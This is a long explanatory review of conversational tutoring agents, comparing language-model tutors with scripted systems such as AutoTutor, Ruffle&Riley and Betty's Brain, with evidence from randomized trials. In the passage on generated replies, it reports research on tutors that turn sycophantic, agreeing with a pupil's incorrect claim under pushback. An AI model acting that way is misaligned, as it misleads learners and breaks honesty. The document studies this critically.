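# Dialogue agents as peers, mentors and collaborators for learners, compared with scripted tutors

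## What these agents are and how a scripted tutor differs

In education, a dialogue agent is a program that converses with a learner in ordinary language, by text or by voice. AutoTutor did this from a prepared script many years before ChatGPT, but most teaching software was narrower. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier generation as largely a set of adaptive problems with feedback and hints. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that compose their replies word by word, have made open conversation quick to build. A developer can now create a tutor by writing a page of instructions in plain English, and can turn the same model into a classmate or a writing partner by changing the instructions.

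### Tutor, peer, mentor, collaborator

*Investigating Students' Preferences for AI Roles in Mathematical Modelling* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's role as the persona that shapes what help it offers, when, and in what form. That is a fair start, but it is more useful to ask who holds the knowledge, sets the goal and does the work, because a friendly persona can go with almost any division of labour.

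| Role | Who holds the knowledge | Who sets the goal | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | The agent | The course, or the agent | The learner, with help |
| Peer | Both, on a roughly equal footing | The course, or both together | Both, or the learner by explaining |
| Mentor | The agent has the wider experience; the learner knows the project | The learner | The learner |
| Collaborator | Each has a part | Both together | Both, on one shared product |

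In the familiar role of tutor, the agent can solve a problem that the learner cannot yet solve, and its skill lies in helping without simply giving the answer. A good tutor offers scaffolding, which is temporary help with a step the learner could not yet do alone, or uses Socratic questioning, which leads the learner to the answer through questions.

A peer agent appears as a fellow learner. *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents* (2026) ties the value of this role to perceived equality of expertise, which suits a learner and an agent working out an idea together. Ravi et al. (2026), in *Exploring Teachers' Perspectives on Using Conversational AI Agents for Group Collaboration*, describe the contrast with a tutor as learning with a computer instead of from one. The equality is simulated, because a language model playing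 a confused twelve-year-old can usually do the sum and acts confused only while it follows its instruction to do so. With a teachable agent, such as Betty's Brain, the learner teaches the agent and learns by explaining.

Mentors and collaborators are easier to mix up. *An Ontology of Co-Creative AI Systems* (2023), a conceptual paper on software that makes things together with people, distinguishes a coach, which helps a person improve without working on the product, from a teammate, which can change the shared product. With a teammate, either side may start a change. A mentor agent, which guides a learner's longer project, goals or choices, fits the coach role, and a collaborator fits the teammate role. Collaborators need not contribute equally. Ong, De Jesus and colleagues (2025), in *Shared storytelling with a virtual learning companion*, built an agent that suggests story text as a co-author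 while the child remains the main author.

Researchers do not use these labels consistently. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) gave one model, GPT-5 Instant, three sets of instructions. The "tutor" had to ask guiding questions and withhold the final answer. The "solver" had to give the full solution without explaining it. The "collaborator" had to explain its approach and then give the final answer, which leaves the student with little more to do than the solver does. Comparing collaborators across studies therefore requires reading the instructions each one was given.

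A role also doesn't depend on a particular technology. Ong and colleagues list tutors, mentors, facilitators, learning companions and teachable agents that predate language models. They note that this earlier work used canned responses, which are fixed messages that appear whenever an input matches a stored pattern. A language model generates its replies instead.

### One wrong sum, three systems

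Suppose a pupil writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, adding the numerators together and the denominators together. The correct answer is 5/6. This error is common enough that *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* (2026) includes it in a fixed list of misconceptions as "Adding_across", with the example 1/3 + 2/5 = 3/8.

*Sharing a unit, measuring a length* (2026), an analysis of how to teach fractions from Grade 1 to Grade 8, connects the error with pupils who see a fraction as two whole numbers separated by a bar. It also contains two facts that a good reply could use. First, 2/5 is smaller than 1/2, so the pupil's "sum" is less than one of the numbers being added. Second, adding tops and bottoms is correct for some ratios, so the pupil may well have come across the rule somewhere it worked. For example, a player who scores one penalty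 out of two, and later one out of three, has scored two out of five.

**A program that returns a score** compares the pupil's answer, 2/5, with the stored answer, 5/6, and can detect only that they don't match. Its output is summative feedback, a judgement given after the work is finished, such as a cross or a mark of 6 out of 10 for the whole sheet. A pupil who adds across on every question can get the same mark as one who guesses. Pupils also have nowhere to type an objection such as "but you add the tops and the bottoms".

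**A scripted tutor**, whose authors wrote its questions, hints and branches in advance, can do much better if they foresaw the error. The author writes a rule that shows message 14 if the top of the answer is the sum of the tops and the bottom is the sum of the bottoms. The message might read, "You can only add pieces of the same size. How many sixths make a half?" This is formative feedback, which arrives while the pupil can still change course, and it addresses the actual mistake. Then the pupil types the objection. If the author foresaw that too, another message appears, perhaps comparing 2/5 with 1/2. If not, the program repeats the hint or shows a generic message such as "Let's try that again." Worse, if a rule checks for the words "add" and "tops", the program may classify the objection as the correct statement that you add the tops once the bottoms match, and praise the pupil for the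 misconception.

A language model can help a scripted tutor without writing anything the pupil sees. *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* prompts a model to sort a pupil's explanation into one of the listed types, including one for explanations too vague to place. A designer could attach a checked message to each type. The tutor would then interpret free text much better, but its replies would still be fixed.

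A tutor that composes each reply doesn't depend on a list of foreseen errors. Given the sum and the objection, it may produce something like "That works for scores, one out of two and then one out of three. Here we are adding lengths. Is 2/5 of a bar longer or shorter than half of it?" This reply addresses the pupil's own reason. It also does well by the criteria in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), under which a reply should be factually correct, address the core misunderstanding, and offer hints or targeted questions without giving away the full solution.

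With another pupil, the same tutor may state that the answer is 5/6. This is answer leakage, in which a tutor gives away a solution it was meant to let the learner find. The tutor may also give in to a pupil who pushes back. "But you add the tops and the bottoms" is a mild example of such pressure. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) argues that tutors of this kind need to be tested for agreeing with pupils under such pressure. In its sample lines, a pupil cites notes that give the wrong version, or a stressed pupil just wants a yes. The paper's instruction for a tutor includes "don't validate incorrect claims".

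### Where a generated reply comes from

Each time the pupil sends a message, the software assembles one long text. The developer's instructions, often called the system prompt, stand at its head, and the pupil normally does not see them. The conversation so far comes next, with the newest message last. From this text the model computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every token, which may be a piece of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. If I stands for the instructions and C for the conversation, the probability of a reply with the words w₁ to wₙ is

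P(w₁, …, wₙ | I, C) = P(w₁ | I, C) × P(w₂ | I, C, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | I, C, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This makes the agent flexible. The pupil's objection is part of C, so it shifts the probability of every word in the reply, even if no one anticipated the objection. If the pupil mentioned football six messages ago, that is in C too. Changing I produces a different tutor without reprogramming.

The unpredictability has the same source. An instruction such as "do not give the final answer" makes some words less likely but does not rule them out. A scripted tutor cannot reveal 5/6 if none of its messages contain it, whatever the pupil types. The agent's software also usually picks words partly at random, so an identical conversation can continue in two different ways. A developer can set it to take the most likely word every time, which removes most of that variation. Pupils still word things differently,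 and a small early difference can change the rest of the conversation.

People who write such instructions are fairly open about the fact that models do not always follow them reliably. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) presented a tutoring mode for ChatGPT that ran on instructions the company had written with teachers and other specialists. The company chose this method because it could revise the instructions quickly, and accepted that it would cause "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. *Instructors as Innovators* (2024), a collection of ready-made instructions for teachers, includes one that makes a model play a novice student, with a warning that the AI does not always follow every direction and that teachers need to test and adjust the text.

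### What a script guarantees

With a script, someone can read every message before any pupil does, which matters more if unchecked messages are often bad. Vanacore and colleagues report two checks on hints that language models wrote for exercises. In one, human experts discarded between 25% and 47% of GPT-3.5's hints, depending on the topic. In the other, GPT-4 reviewed its own hints and marked 14% as inaccurate or wrong for the pupils' grade, and human reviewers found no further errors. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones presumably do better. The hints also worked about as well as human-written ones, so one sensible approach is to generate messages, check them, and then use them as a fixed script. A live conversation leaves no time for checking unless a person or a second program screens the model's messages before the pupil sees them.

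A scripted tutor also gives the same message to every pupil who makes the same error at the same point. A teacher who hears a complaint can therefore reproduce what happened, and a correction to the script applies to everyone from then on. Researchers can describe exactly what the pupils in a trial received.

The people who write a script can map every route through it and check that each one reaches common denominators and none strays into a pupil's troubles at home. The script can still be dull or mistaken, and it cannot help a pupil whose difficulty nobody foresaw. Scripts are also expensive to write, as Vanacore and colleagues note of earlier conversational systems such as AutoTutor.

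The lack of a known path affects how these agents can be regulated. Li and Zheng (2026), in *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents*, point out that nobody can fully predict or control the agents' behaviour in advance. This complicates the usual ways of approving educational materials, such as having a committee read a textbook.

### Four design choices

Li and Zheng conducted a scoping review, which maps what researchers have built in a young field but does not assess how well it works. They searched five databases for work from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to the end of January 2025. They began with 1,254 records, read 160 papers in full and kept 52. They sort the agents by four choices, each of which would change what happens to the pupil with the fractions.

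Some agents are reactive, meaning they wait until the learner asks for help. CodeAid, a programming assistant, responds once a student picks a function such as "Help Fix Code". A proactive agent watches the work and steps in unasked, so it could comment on 2/5 before the pupil suspected a mistake. That suits pupils who do not know they need help, but the agent has to monitor them continuously, and Li and Zheng warn that pupils may express themselves less freely under surveillance.

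A dialogue agent may have one role or several. Iris, a tutor for computer science students, only gives subtle hints and counter-questions on programming exercises. PeerGPT, for groups of children, is both moderator and participant. MAIC, an online course system, divides the roles among a teacher agent, teaching assistants and simulated classmates. The reviewers suggest that mixing roles makes it less clear who has authority. A child could reasonably wonder whether the "classmate" who disagrees about 5/6 is only pretending not to understand.

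An agent may cover one subject or any subject. AnatomyGPT draws on open textbooks on anatomy, physiology and histology, which lowers the risk of invented facts but takes experts' time. Kids Ask trains children to ask open-ended questions in any subject. A general agent is easier to reuse but more likely to be wrong on specifics.

Finally, an agent may stand alone or run inside other software. The Python Pedagogical Agent works entirely in a ChatGPT window, where students paste in their code. Iris runs inside a learning platform, so it can use the problem statement, the student's code and the automatic test results. An integrated fractions tutor could use a record showing that the pupil had wrongly added numerators and denominators separately four times that week, while a standalone tutor would have only what the pupil typed. Integration takes more engineering and gives the software access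 to more data about children.

The review is limited because its search ended almost two years ago and only one author did the first screening of abstracts. Li and Zheng found that many of the systems had little basis in learning-science theory and that few studies examined how teachers use them in real classrooms. They also saw a need for experiments that compare learning outcomes.

### How trials measure learning

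The standard experiment is the randomized trial, in which researchers use a lottery to decide which pupils or classes get the agent and which form the control group. Pupils who choose a tutor differ from those who don't, often in motivation, but with enough pupils, random assignment evens out such differences. A gap in later test scores then reflects the difference between the agent and whatever the control group had instead, whether that was nothing, a worksheet or a human teacher.

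Tests have different scales, so researchers express the gap in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group:

effect = (average score with the agent − average score without it) ÷ SD

If scores have an SD of 10 points and the agent's group scores 3 points higher, the effect is 0.3 SD, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. If all the pupils in a study are struggling, the SD may be only 6 points, and the same 3-point gain becomes 0.5 SD. In *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) suspect that this narrower spread inflates some results from small programmes for selected pupils.

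Many pupils who receive a tool barely use it. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned a tool, whether or not pupils use it. If half the pupils never log in and the other half gain 0.3 SD, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.15 SD. Kraft and colleagues prefer this measure because a school that buys a tool will also have pupils who don't use it.

Human tutoring, the usual benchmark, has an average effect of about 0.3 SD. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2024), in *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning*, pooled 89 randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.288 SD, with 0.268 in mathematics. An earlier version of their analysis found 0.37 SD. That figure was the basis for a 2020 claim, recalled by Barnum (2026) in *High-dosage tutoring was supposed to transform learning. What happened?*, that regular tutoring might lift an average student to the 65th percentile.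 Kraft and colleagues equate 0.3 to 0.4 SD with roughly what American pupils in the upper elementary grades learn in reading in a school year. Technology executives like to quote 2 SD, a figure from small studies by Benjamin Bloom's doctoral students in the 1980s, but nothing in the pooled trials comes near it.

Even 0.3 is high for a large programme. Across 265 trials, Kraft and colleagues found a pooled effect of 0.42 SD, but in their preferred samples of larger American programmes, the effect was 0.21 for those serving 400 to 999 students and 0.16 for those serving 1,000 or more. An app that a whole district adopts should be compared with the 0.16.

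Human tutoring can also fail. Pedro (2026), in *About tutoring*, describes a randomized trial by Elizabeth Huffaker and colleagues with 3,398 students in a Texas school district, where human tutors worked online with about three students at a time. Tutoring had no significant effect on two mathematics tests and one reading test, and the tutored group scored 0.09 SD lower on the state reading test. Students who attended at least one session averaged 10 of the planned 30 hours, mostly with a different tutor each time, and the control group also had extra help. Pedro warns against blaming the delivery too readily, because if we credit a method for every success but blame its delivery for every failure, no trial could ever show that the method itself is at fault.

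## AutoTutor: conversation from a prepared script

AutoTutor is a scripted tutor that lets learners type answers in their own words. Arthur Graesser's group at the University of Memphis started the project in 1997, and the group's related systems later taught computer literacy, physics, biology and critical thinking. An animated head speaks the tutor's prepared lines, and the hard part is choosing one that fits an unexpected reply.

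The group modelled the program on ordinary tutors rather than outstanding ones. It studied about 100 hours of sessions in which graduate students taught undergraduates research methods and high-school students taught younger pupils algebra. These tutors seldom worked out exactly what a student had misunderstood. They asked a question, heard an answer, gave a word or two of feedback, helped the student improve the answer, and then asked whether the student understood. *Simulating Human Tutor Dialog Moves in AutoTutor* (Person, Graesser and colleagues, 2001) describes how the program reproduces such moves.

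### How one question unfolds

Why2-AutoTutor, a physics version of AutoTutor, asked which vehicle experiences the greater impact force in a head-on collision between a light car and a massive truck, and which undergoes the greater change in motion. *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) lists the three expectations and five likely misconceptions prepared for this question. The expectations are the points a good answer contains: the vehicles exert equal forces on each other, the forces act in opposite directions, and the same force accelerates a lighter object more. One of the misconceptions is that a lighter object exerts less force than a heavier one.

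The script also supplies the tutor's lines for each expectation. They come in four kinds, each giving away more than the last:

1. A pump is a general nudge, such as "What else?"
2. A hint points towards the idea, perhaps by asking how the force on the car compares with the force on the truck.
3. A prompt asks for a missing word, as in "In size, the two forces are...?"
4. An assertion states the point outright.

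The program first decides whether a reply is a statement, a question or a remark such as "I'm lost". It responds to a question with a paragraph from a physics textbook, though students rarely asked questions. It compares a statement with every expectation and misconception on the list. It then picks an expectation the learner has not yet covered and goes through the four kinds of line in order, stopping as soon as the learner covers it. A strong student may need only the nudge, while a weaker one goes all the way to the assertion.

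If a reply resembles a misconception, Why2-AutoTutor asks a question to check for it and then corrects the mistake in a single turn. After covering the last point, it asks the learner for a complete answer and displays an ideal one. A physics problem with many expectations can take 30 to 100 turns.

### Matching words by latent semantic analysis

All of this depends on recognising when the learner has made a given point. AutoTutor's main tool for this was latent semantic analysis (LSA), a statistical method that estimates how close two pieces of text are in meaning, based on which words their words tend to appear with in a large collection of documents.

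The preparation happens once. Software builds a table of how often each word occurs in each document, with a row for every word and a column for every document. A technique called singular value decomposition then compresses the table, usually to between 100 and 500 columns, so that each word becomes a list of a few hundred numbers, or a vector. "Crash" and "collision" have similar vectors if they appear in similar documents, even if they never appear in the same document. The first AutoTutor used a fairly small collection of two computer-literacy textbooks, 30 articles and the tutor's own script.

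To score a reply, the program adds up the vectors of its words to get a single vector, r. It does the same for the expectation to get e, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (r · e) ÷ (|r| × |e|)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. In a space with only two dimensions, with r at (4, 3) and e at (3, 4), the score would be (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have nothing in common. The program treats an expectation as covered if its score reaches a threshold set by the designers.

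For example, an expectation might be "The car and the truck exert equal forces on each other", with a threshold of 0.70. The scores here are invented, and each covers everything the learner has written so far. The learner first writes, "The car's motion changes more because it is lighter." This is true but belongs to a different expectation, so the score is only 0.32 and the tutor replies with a pump. The learner adds, "There is a force when they hit." The score rises to 0.51, and the tutor gives the hint about comparing the two forces. The learner then writes, "The force on the car is the same size as the force on the truck." The score reaches 0.78, so the tutor moves on without giving the prompt or the assertion.

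Suppose the third reply had been "Neither one gets shoved any harder than the other." It is just as correct, and arguably shows better understanding, but the word "shove" seldom appears in physics textbooks. The score rises only to 0.54, which is below the threshold, so the tutor prompts the learner for something the learner has just said.

LSA can also give wrong answers high scores, because it ignores word order and doesn't capture how "not" changes a sentence's meaning. "The truck pushes the car" and "the car pushes the truck" get identical scores, and "The force on the car is not the same size as the force on the truck" would score almost as high as the correct version.

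LSA still worked better than this might suggest, at least in an easy subject. On 192 answers about computer literacy, its scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the average ratings of four human experts (1 is perfect agreement). The two graduate students among those experts had a correlation of 0.51 with each other, and the two more advanced experts 0.78. In physics, where small words affect the meaning more, LSA's correlation was only 0.29. The Memphis group later added word matching and hand-written patterns for particular phrases. These raised agreement to 0.67, close to the 0.69 between trained people, but made each expectation more work to write.

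### Learning gains and the bystander test

Students learned from AutoTutor despite its mistakes. Graesser, Lu and colleagues (2004), in *AutoTutor*, put the gain at about 0.70 SD for deep comprehension, which is tested with questions that ask for reasons and explanations rather than facts. Results varied a great deal between experiments. VanLehn and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons with reading a computer-literacy textbook, in which AutoTutor's advantage on deep questions was 0.28 and 0.23 SD.

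These numbers are hard to compare with the average of about 0.3 SD for human tutoring in school trials, partly because of the tests used. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), which pooled 50 evaluations of tutoring programs, found a median gain of 0.66 SD. The gain depended heavily on whether researchers used a locally developed test or a standardized one. A test written to fit the lesson is more likely to show a program's effect than a general examination.

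AutoTutor also did well on a test of how human it seemed. In Alan Turing's original proposal, a judge converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. Person and Graesser (2002), in *Human or Computer?*, used a "bystander" version, in which judges instead read tutoring transcripts and decided whether particular tutor turns came from AutoTutor or a person. They could not tell the difference. Erkel, Person and Graesser (2002), in *AutoTutor Passes the Bystander Turing Test*, got the same result when comparing AutoTutor with skilled human tutors. Their participants considered some kinds of moves better teaching than others, regardless of which tutor made them.

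This is a much weaker test than Turing's. People wrote AutoTutor's lines, so it would be odd if single lines sounded mechanical, and "What else?" reads the same whoever produces it. Judging single turns also leaves out whether the conversation is coherent. VanLehn and colleagues give an example from Why2-Atlas, a second physics tutor with a different dialogue system. A student answers a question about the sizes of two forces with "Same magnitudes but opposite directions." The program registers only "same" and asks about the directions. The question looks sensible on its own, but the student has just answered it and knows that the program missed part of the answer. Bystanders also can't judge whether students learned anything.

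### Did the dialogue itself help?

A tutor that beats a textbook may do so because of the conversation, or because it covers better-chosen material. Kurt VanLehn approached the problem in a 2011 review, *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, which sorted programs by how closely they follow a learner's work. With answer-based tutoring, the learner works on paper and enters only the result. A step-based program responds to each line of the working. Substep-based tutoring goes further and discusses the reasoning behind a single step; slides by VanLehn (2012) illustrate this level with a tutorial dialogue. Many researchers assumed that learning would keep rising as the interaction became finer. The review compared each kind with teaching of the same content without tutoring:

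| Kind of tutoring | Commonly believed effect | Effect found |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based program | 0.3 SD | 0.31 SD |
| Intelligent tutoring system (mostly step or substep) | 1.0 SD | 0.76 SD |
| Human tutor | 2.0 SD | 0.79 SD |

The answer-based result comes from the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a summary of the review that treats step-based, substep-based and human tutoring as equally effective. The gain therefore comes from moving from feedback on answers to feedback on steps, and then levels off. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* applies the idea to physics homework. A student might click a button to speak to a human tutor who can see the screen, or use Andes, a program that checks each step. On this theory, the two should help about equally, and both should help more than feedback on the final answer alone. AutoTutor's conversation about reasoning, the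 expensive part to build, would then add little beyond checking steps. Still, the review mostly compares results from different experiments, and variation in their subjects and tests could hide a moderate difference.

In their 2007 paper, VanLehn and colleagues had tested dialogue more directly, in seven experiments where they tried to hold the content constant. For the first, they turned Why2-Atlas's dialogues into short written lessons that stated what the tutor would have asked, such as the direction of gravity on a pumpkin. All 86 students who finished had already studied some college physics. They wrote an answer to each of ten problems, then either discussed it with a human or computer tutor or read the lessons and revised their answer. The human tutors also typed their side of the conversation.

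All four groups improved by about the same amount, although the researchers had expected human tutors to do better than reading, with the programs in between. After adjustment for earlier knowledge, the readers scored 79% on the multiple-choice test, against 77% with human tutors, 78% with Why2-Atlas and 76% with AutoTutor. The readers worked for only about an hour, while students with human tutors worked for two and those with the programs for nearly three. VanLehn and colleagues suspect that the programs took so long partly because they often failed to recognize correct statements and made students repeat themselves. With around 20 students in each group, the experiment could have detected an advantage of a full standard deviation, but might easily have missed one of 0.3 standard deviations.

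When the researchers replaced the lessons with passages from an ordinary physics textbook, AutoTutor students outperformed the readers by 1.02 SD. The textbook readers did no better than students who had received no teaching. They had spent less time studying (about 80 minutes, compared with 126 for AutoTutor students), had written no answers, and had read text that was broader and less tightly connected than the lessons. The lack of writing is a less likely explanation, at least for beginners, because in a later experiment students who only read the lessons learned as much as those who wrote answers. Much of AutoTutor's advantage over textbooks seems to have come from text aimed directly at the test problems.

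Dialogue did help when the material was too hard. In the fourth experiment, students who had never taken college physics worked on problems meant for those who had. Typed tutoring by a human beat the written lessons by 0.80 SD, and spoken tutoring beat them by 1.64 SD. The fifth experiment used a shorter version of the material and showed no overall difference, but among students with low starting scores, spoken human tutoring again beat reading, by 0.69 SD. When the researchers rewrote the material for beginners, most of tutoring's advantage disappeared. They suggest that a tutor helps most in the "zone of proximal development", which covers work that a learner can do with help but not alone. This explanation fits the pattern well, although they proposed it after seeing the results.

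However, it was human tutors who produced the large gains in that zone. Among the weaker students in the fifth experiment, those taught by human tutors had an adjusted score of 62%, compared with 46% for both AutoTutor and reading, possibly because a person can notice a gap in a student's knowledge that the script doesn't cover. For instance, the lessons assumed that readers knew how to analyse horizontal and vertical motion separately. A beginner may never have done this, and a human tutor could stop to explain it. The strongest evidence for AutoTutor over the matched lessons came from an experiment with a delayed test and harder questions. AutoTutor led on 14 of 17 measures, but none of the differences was statistically reliable.

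### The cost of a script, and Ruffle&Riley

Preparing those ten physics problems took a lot of work. The team began with 53 candidates, collected written solutions from 120 students and four experts, studied transcripts of a physicist tutoring, and worked out each solution as a formal proof. Two physicists and a cognitive scientist then wrote the ideal answers. The problems averaged 4.6 expectations and 4.8 misconceptions each. The developers of Why2-Atlas ran out of time before the first experiment, and the program could analyse students' essays on only five of the ten problems.

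*Ruffle&Riley* (Schmucker, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates that early tutoring programs took 200 to 300 hours of preparation for each hour of teaching. Authoring software later cut this to about 40 hours in one mathematics system. Schmucker and colleagues found no firm figure for AutoTutor. Its authoring tool let someone with little technical training write a simple script in under an hour, but the phrase patterns and more complex branches still needed a specialist.

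Language models have since replaced most of these components. A model can interpret "neither one gets shoved any harder" without a hand-written pattern, and a line in its instructions can specify the progression from nudge to hint to prompt. LSA and fixed dialogue rules are now mainly of historical interest as ways to run a tutor. The list of points that a good answer should contain has remained more relevant, and later projects have combined prepared material with language models in several ways, including teacher-written guidance in trials in Turkey and at Harvard.

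Ruffle&Riley kept AutoTutor's expectations but had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write them. From the text of a lesson, the model generates review questions, a solution to each, and then the facts the solution should contain. For a cell biology question about the meaning of "form follows function", the two expectations are that a cell part's structure supports its job, and that pancreas cells, which make digestive enzymes, have many ribosomes. A teacher can edit the list. The system relies on the model to spot misconceptions during the conversation instead of writing them in advance.

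GPT-4 also plays two characters, who never speak to each other. Ruffle is a student whom the learner teaches, and asks follow-up questions until the learner has covered the script. Riley, a professor, helps on request and asks the learner to revise wrong explanations.

Schmucker and colleagues tested Ruffle&Riley on American adults recruited online, using a 640-word biology lesson. The first study compared it with reading alone and with two simpler chatbots that asked review questions and returned brief feedback with a sample solution. The researchers removed participants who failed attention checks or might have looked up answers, which left 58 of 100. Ruffle&Riley's users averaged 5.19 out of 7 on the final test and the readers 5.07, and scores did not differ significantly among the four groups. But users rated Ruffle&Riley more enjoyable and more helpful than the simpler chatbots.

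The second study used questions meant to test deeper understanding, because conversation had often helped less on tests of recall. It compared 34 users of Ruffle&Riley with 38 readers. Scores out of 6 rose by 1.94 points with Ruffle&Riley and 2.16 with reading, again not a significant difference. The conversation took 20.8 minutes on average, and the reading took 5.5. A modest benefit could go undetected in groups of this size, but the readers gained about four times as many points per minute.

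Engagement was higher with the agents in both studies (5.81 against 4.33, then 5.50 against 5.05, on a seven-point scale), but neither difference was statistically significant. After the second lesson, Ruffle&Riley users rated their own knowledge significantly higher than readers did. They also rated their knowledge before the lesson higher, so the agents may have had little to do with that confidence. Everyone took part in a single session with no delayed test, so the studies don't show whether explaining the material helped people remember it. *Ruffle&Riley* (2023), the first paper on the system, reports that some users started the conversation without reading the lesson.

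In the transcripts from the second study, Schmucker and colleagues found no factual errors in the agents' replies, and 31 of the 34 users finished the whole conversation. In seven of those 31 conversations, however, Ruffle skipped one or two expectations, and in nine it asked for much the same information twice. Ruffle, which ran on GPT-4, also accepted incomplete answers. For example, it would move on after a learner mentioned cellular respiration without explaining what goes in or comes out. AutoTutor had the opposite problem, because its matcher made learners repeat correct answers that it had failed to recognise.

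## Betty's Brain and later agents that learners teach

Ruffle, the student character in Ruffle&Riley, is a recent example of software that the learner teaches. The idea is older and comes from research on people. *Interactive Metacognition*, by Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, reviews experiments in which people who prepared to teach others for a test learned more than people who prepared to take the test themselves.

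Teaching helps partly because the teacher has to explain the steps in order and fill in any that are missing. Watching the pupil also helps. It is hard to solve a difficult problem and check one's own reasoning at the same time, but when the pupil solves the problem, the teacher can concentrate on checking. Schwartz and colleagues cite evidence that young children counting near the limit of their ability noticed an adult's mistakes better than their own. They also describe experiments by Sandra Okita in which schoolchildren learned tricks for mental arithmetic. Half of them only practised, while the others took turns with a computer character and stopped it when they thought it had made a mistake. The children who checked the character became slower and less accurate at first, but eventually did better than those who only practised.

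Teachers who slip into lecturing lose much of this benefit. They also need a reason to make the effort, and a pupil can provide one. In *Teachable Agents and the Protégé Effect*, Chase, Chin and colleagues (2009) found that students work harder to learn for a computer pupil than for themselves, and named this the "protégé effect".

### How Betty answers a question

Betty's Brain, developed by researchers at Vanderbilt and Stanford universities, is a science program for pupils of about 10 to 14. The learner teaches Betty by drawing a map of causes. Each box in the map holds a concept, such as "body temperature", and each arrow means either "increases" or "decreases". The learner can then choose a question from a menu, in the form "If X increases, what happens to Y?" Betty follows the arrows from X to Y, highlighting each one on the screen, and answers. The program adds no knowledge of its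 own. *Teachable Agents*, its developers' account of the system, describes Betty as intelligent "not because she learns on her own" but because she can reason from what she has been taught.

One lesson covers fever. The brain has a set point for body temperature, which rises when germs invade. A learner might draw three links:

1. A higher set point decreases blood flow to the skin.
2. Blood flow to the skin increases heat release.
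3. Heat release decreases body temperature.

If the learner asks what happens to body temperature when the set point increases, Betty works out that blood flow falls, so the body releases less heat and its temperature rises. In effect, the program multiplies the signs of the links: (−1) × (+1) × (−1) = +1, an increase.

If the learner thinks that releasing heat warms the body, they may draw the third link as "increases". The product then becomes (−1) × (+1) × (+1) = −1, and Betty answers that a higher set point makes the body colder. The learner knows that a fever makes people hot, so they can tell that something is wrong and look for the error along the highlighted path.

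Two mistakes can cancel out. If the second link is also wrong, the product is (−1) × (−1) × (+1) = +1, and Betty gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. The software can detect this because it has a correct map that the learner never sees. It asks Betty every possible question and shows the results in a grid, with green for right, red for wrong and yellow for a right answer reached by a wrong path.

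Learners never type free text, so this design avoids AutoTutor's problem of interpreting it. But learners also cannot give Betty reasons or examples, or express doubts to her.

SimStudent, another teachable agent from before language models, does learn for itself. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (Song, Guo and Lin, 2026) describes it as acquiring skills from a human tutor's instruction and examples. A learner might show such a program how to solve 3x = 6 by dividing both sides by 3. The program would form a general rule from this example, which could be wrong for the next equation. Like Betty's Brain, SimStudent needs a hand-built model of its subject and allows only certain teaching actions.

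### Effort and learning in the classroom

In an early classroom comparison, one class of sixth-graders studied global warming with Betty's Brain, while another drew maps in Inspiration, an ordinary concept-mapping program. Over several weeks, the Betty class came to outperform the other, especially on questions that required long chains of causes. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that the pupils had adopted Betty's way of reasoning. Only one class used each program, so other differences between the classes could have contributed. The Betty class also had a map that could answer questions, which would be useful even if pupils didn't think of themselves as teaching.

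Chase and colleagues describe an earlier two-month experiment that dealt with the second problem. Some fifth-graders taught Betty about river ecology. Others made maps that a mentor called Mr. Davis traced through exactly as Betty did. The pupils who taught Betty made more accurate maps, and did so again in a later unit on land ecology, when neither group was using its special version of the software.

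In their first study, Chase and colleagues gave 62 eighth-graders the fever lesson over two class periods. Everyone used the same software, but half were told that the character on the screen was their pupil, while for the other half it represented the student. All of them could also chat online or play a quiz game. Those with a pupil spent nearly twice as long reading about fever and made an average of 12.7 changes to their maps per day, compared with 8.1 for the others. On the first day, the difference came only from believing they had a pupil, because the maps did not affect anyone's score in the game. On the second day, the computer pupils used the students' maps to answer the game's questions, which gave those students another reason to improve the maps.

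The teaching group also did better on the harder test questions, which asked pupils to combine facts or apply them to new situations. Low achievers benefited most. By the second day, the maps of low achievers who taught gave correct answers to 28.5% of the possible questions, against 9.9% for low achievers who worked for themselves. On the hardest test questions, the low achievers who taught matched the high achievers in the other group. These subgroups were small, and the researchers assigned half-classes rather than individual pupils to the two groups.

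To look for reasons, the second study had 24 fifth-graders think aloud as they worked. After one round of the game, they could choose to prepare for another. All the children with a pupil prepared, compared with 64% of the others. Among those who prepared, children with a pupil spent 8.6 minutes on it and the others spent 2.5. Children with pupils talked as if the pupils had thoughts and feelings. One child, whose pupil had just got an answer wrong, said, "Poor Diokiki… I'm sorry, Diokiki." Chase and colleagues suggest that children can put some of the blame for a mistake on the pupil, which makes the mistake easier to admit, and that a faulty map shows them what to fix. They also suggest that children feel they owe it to the pupil to try.

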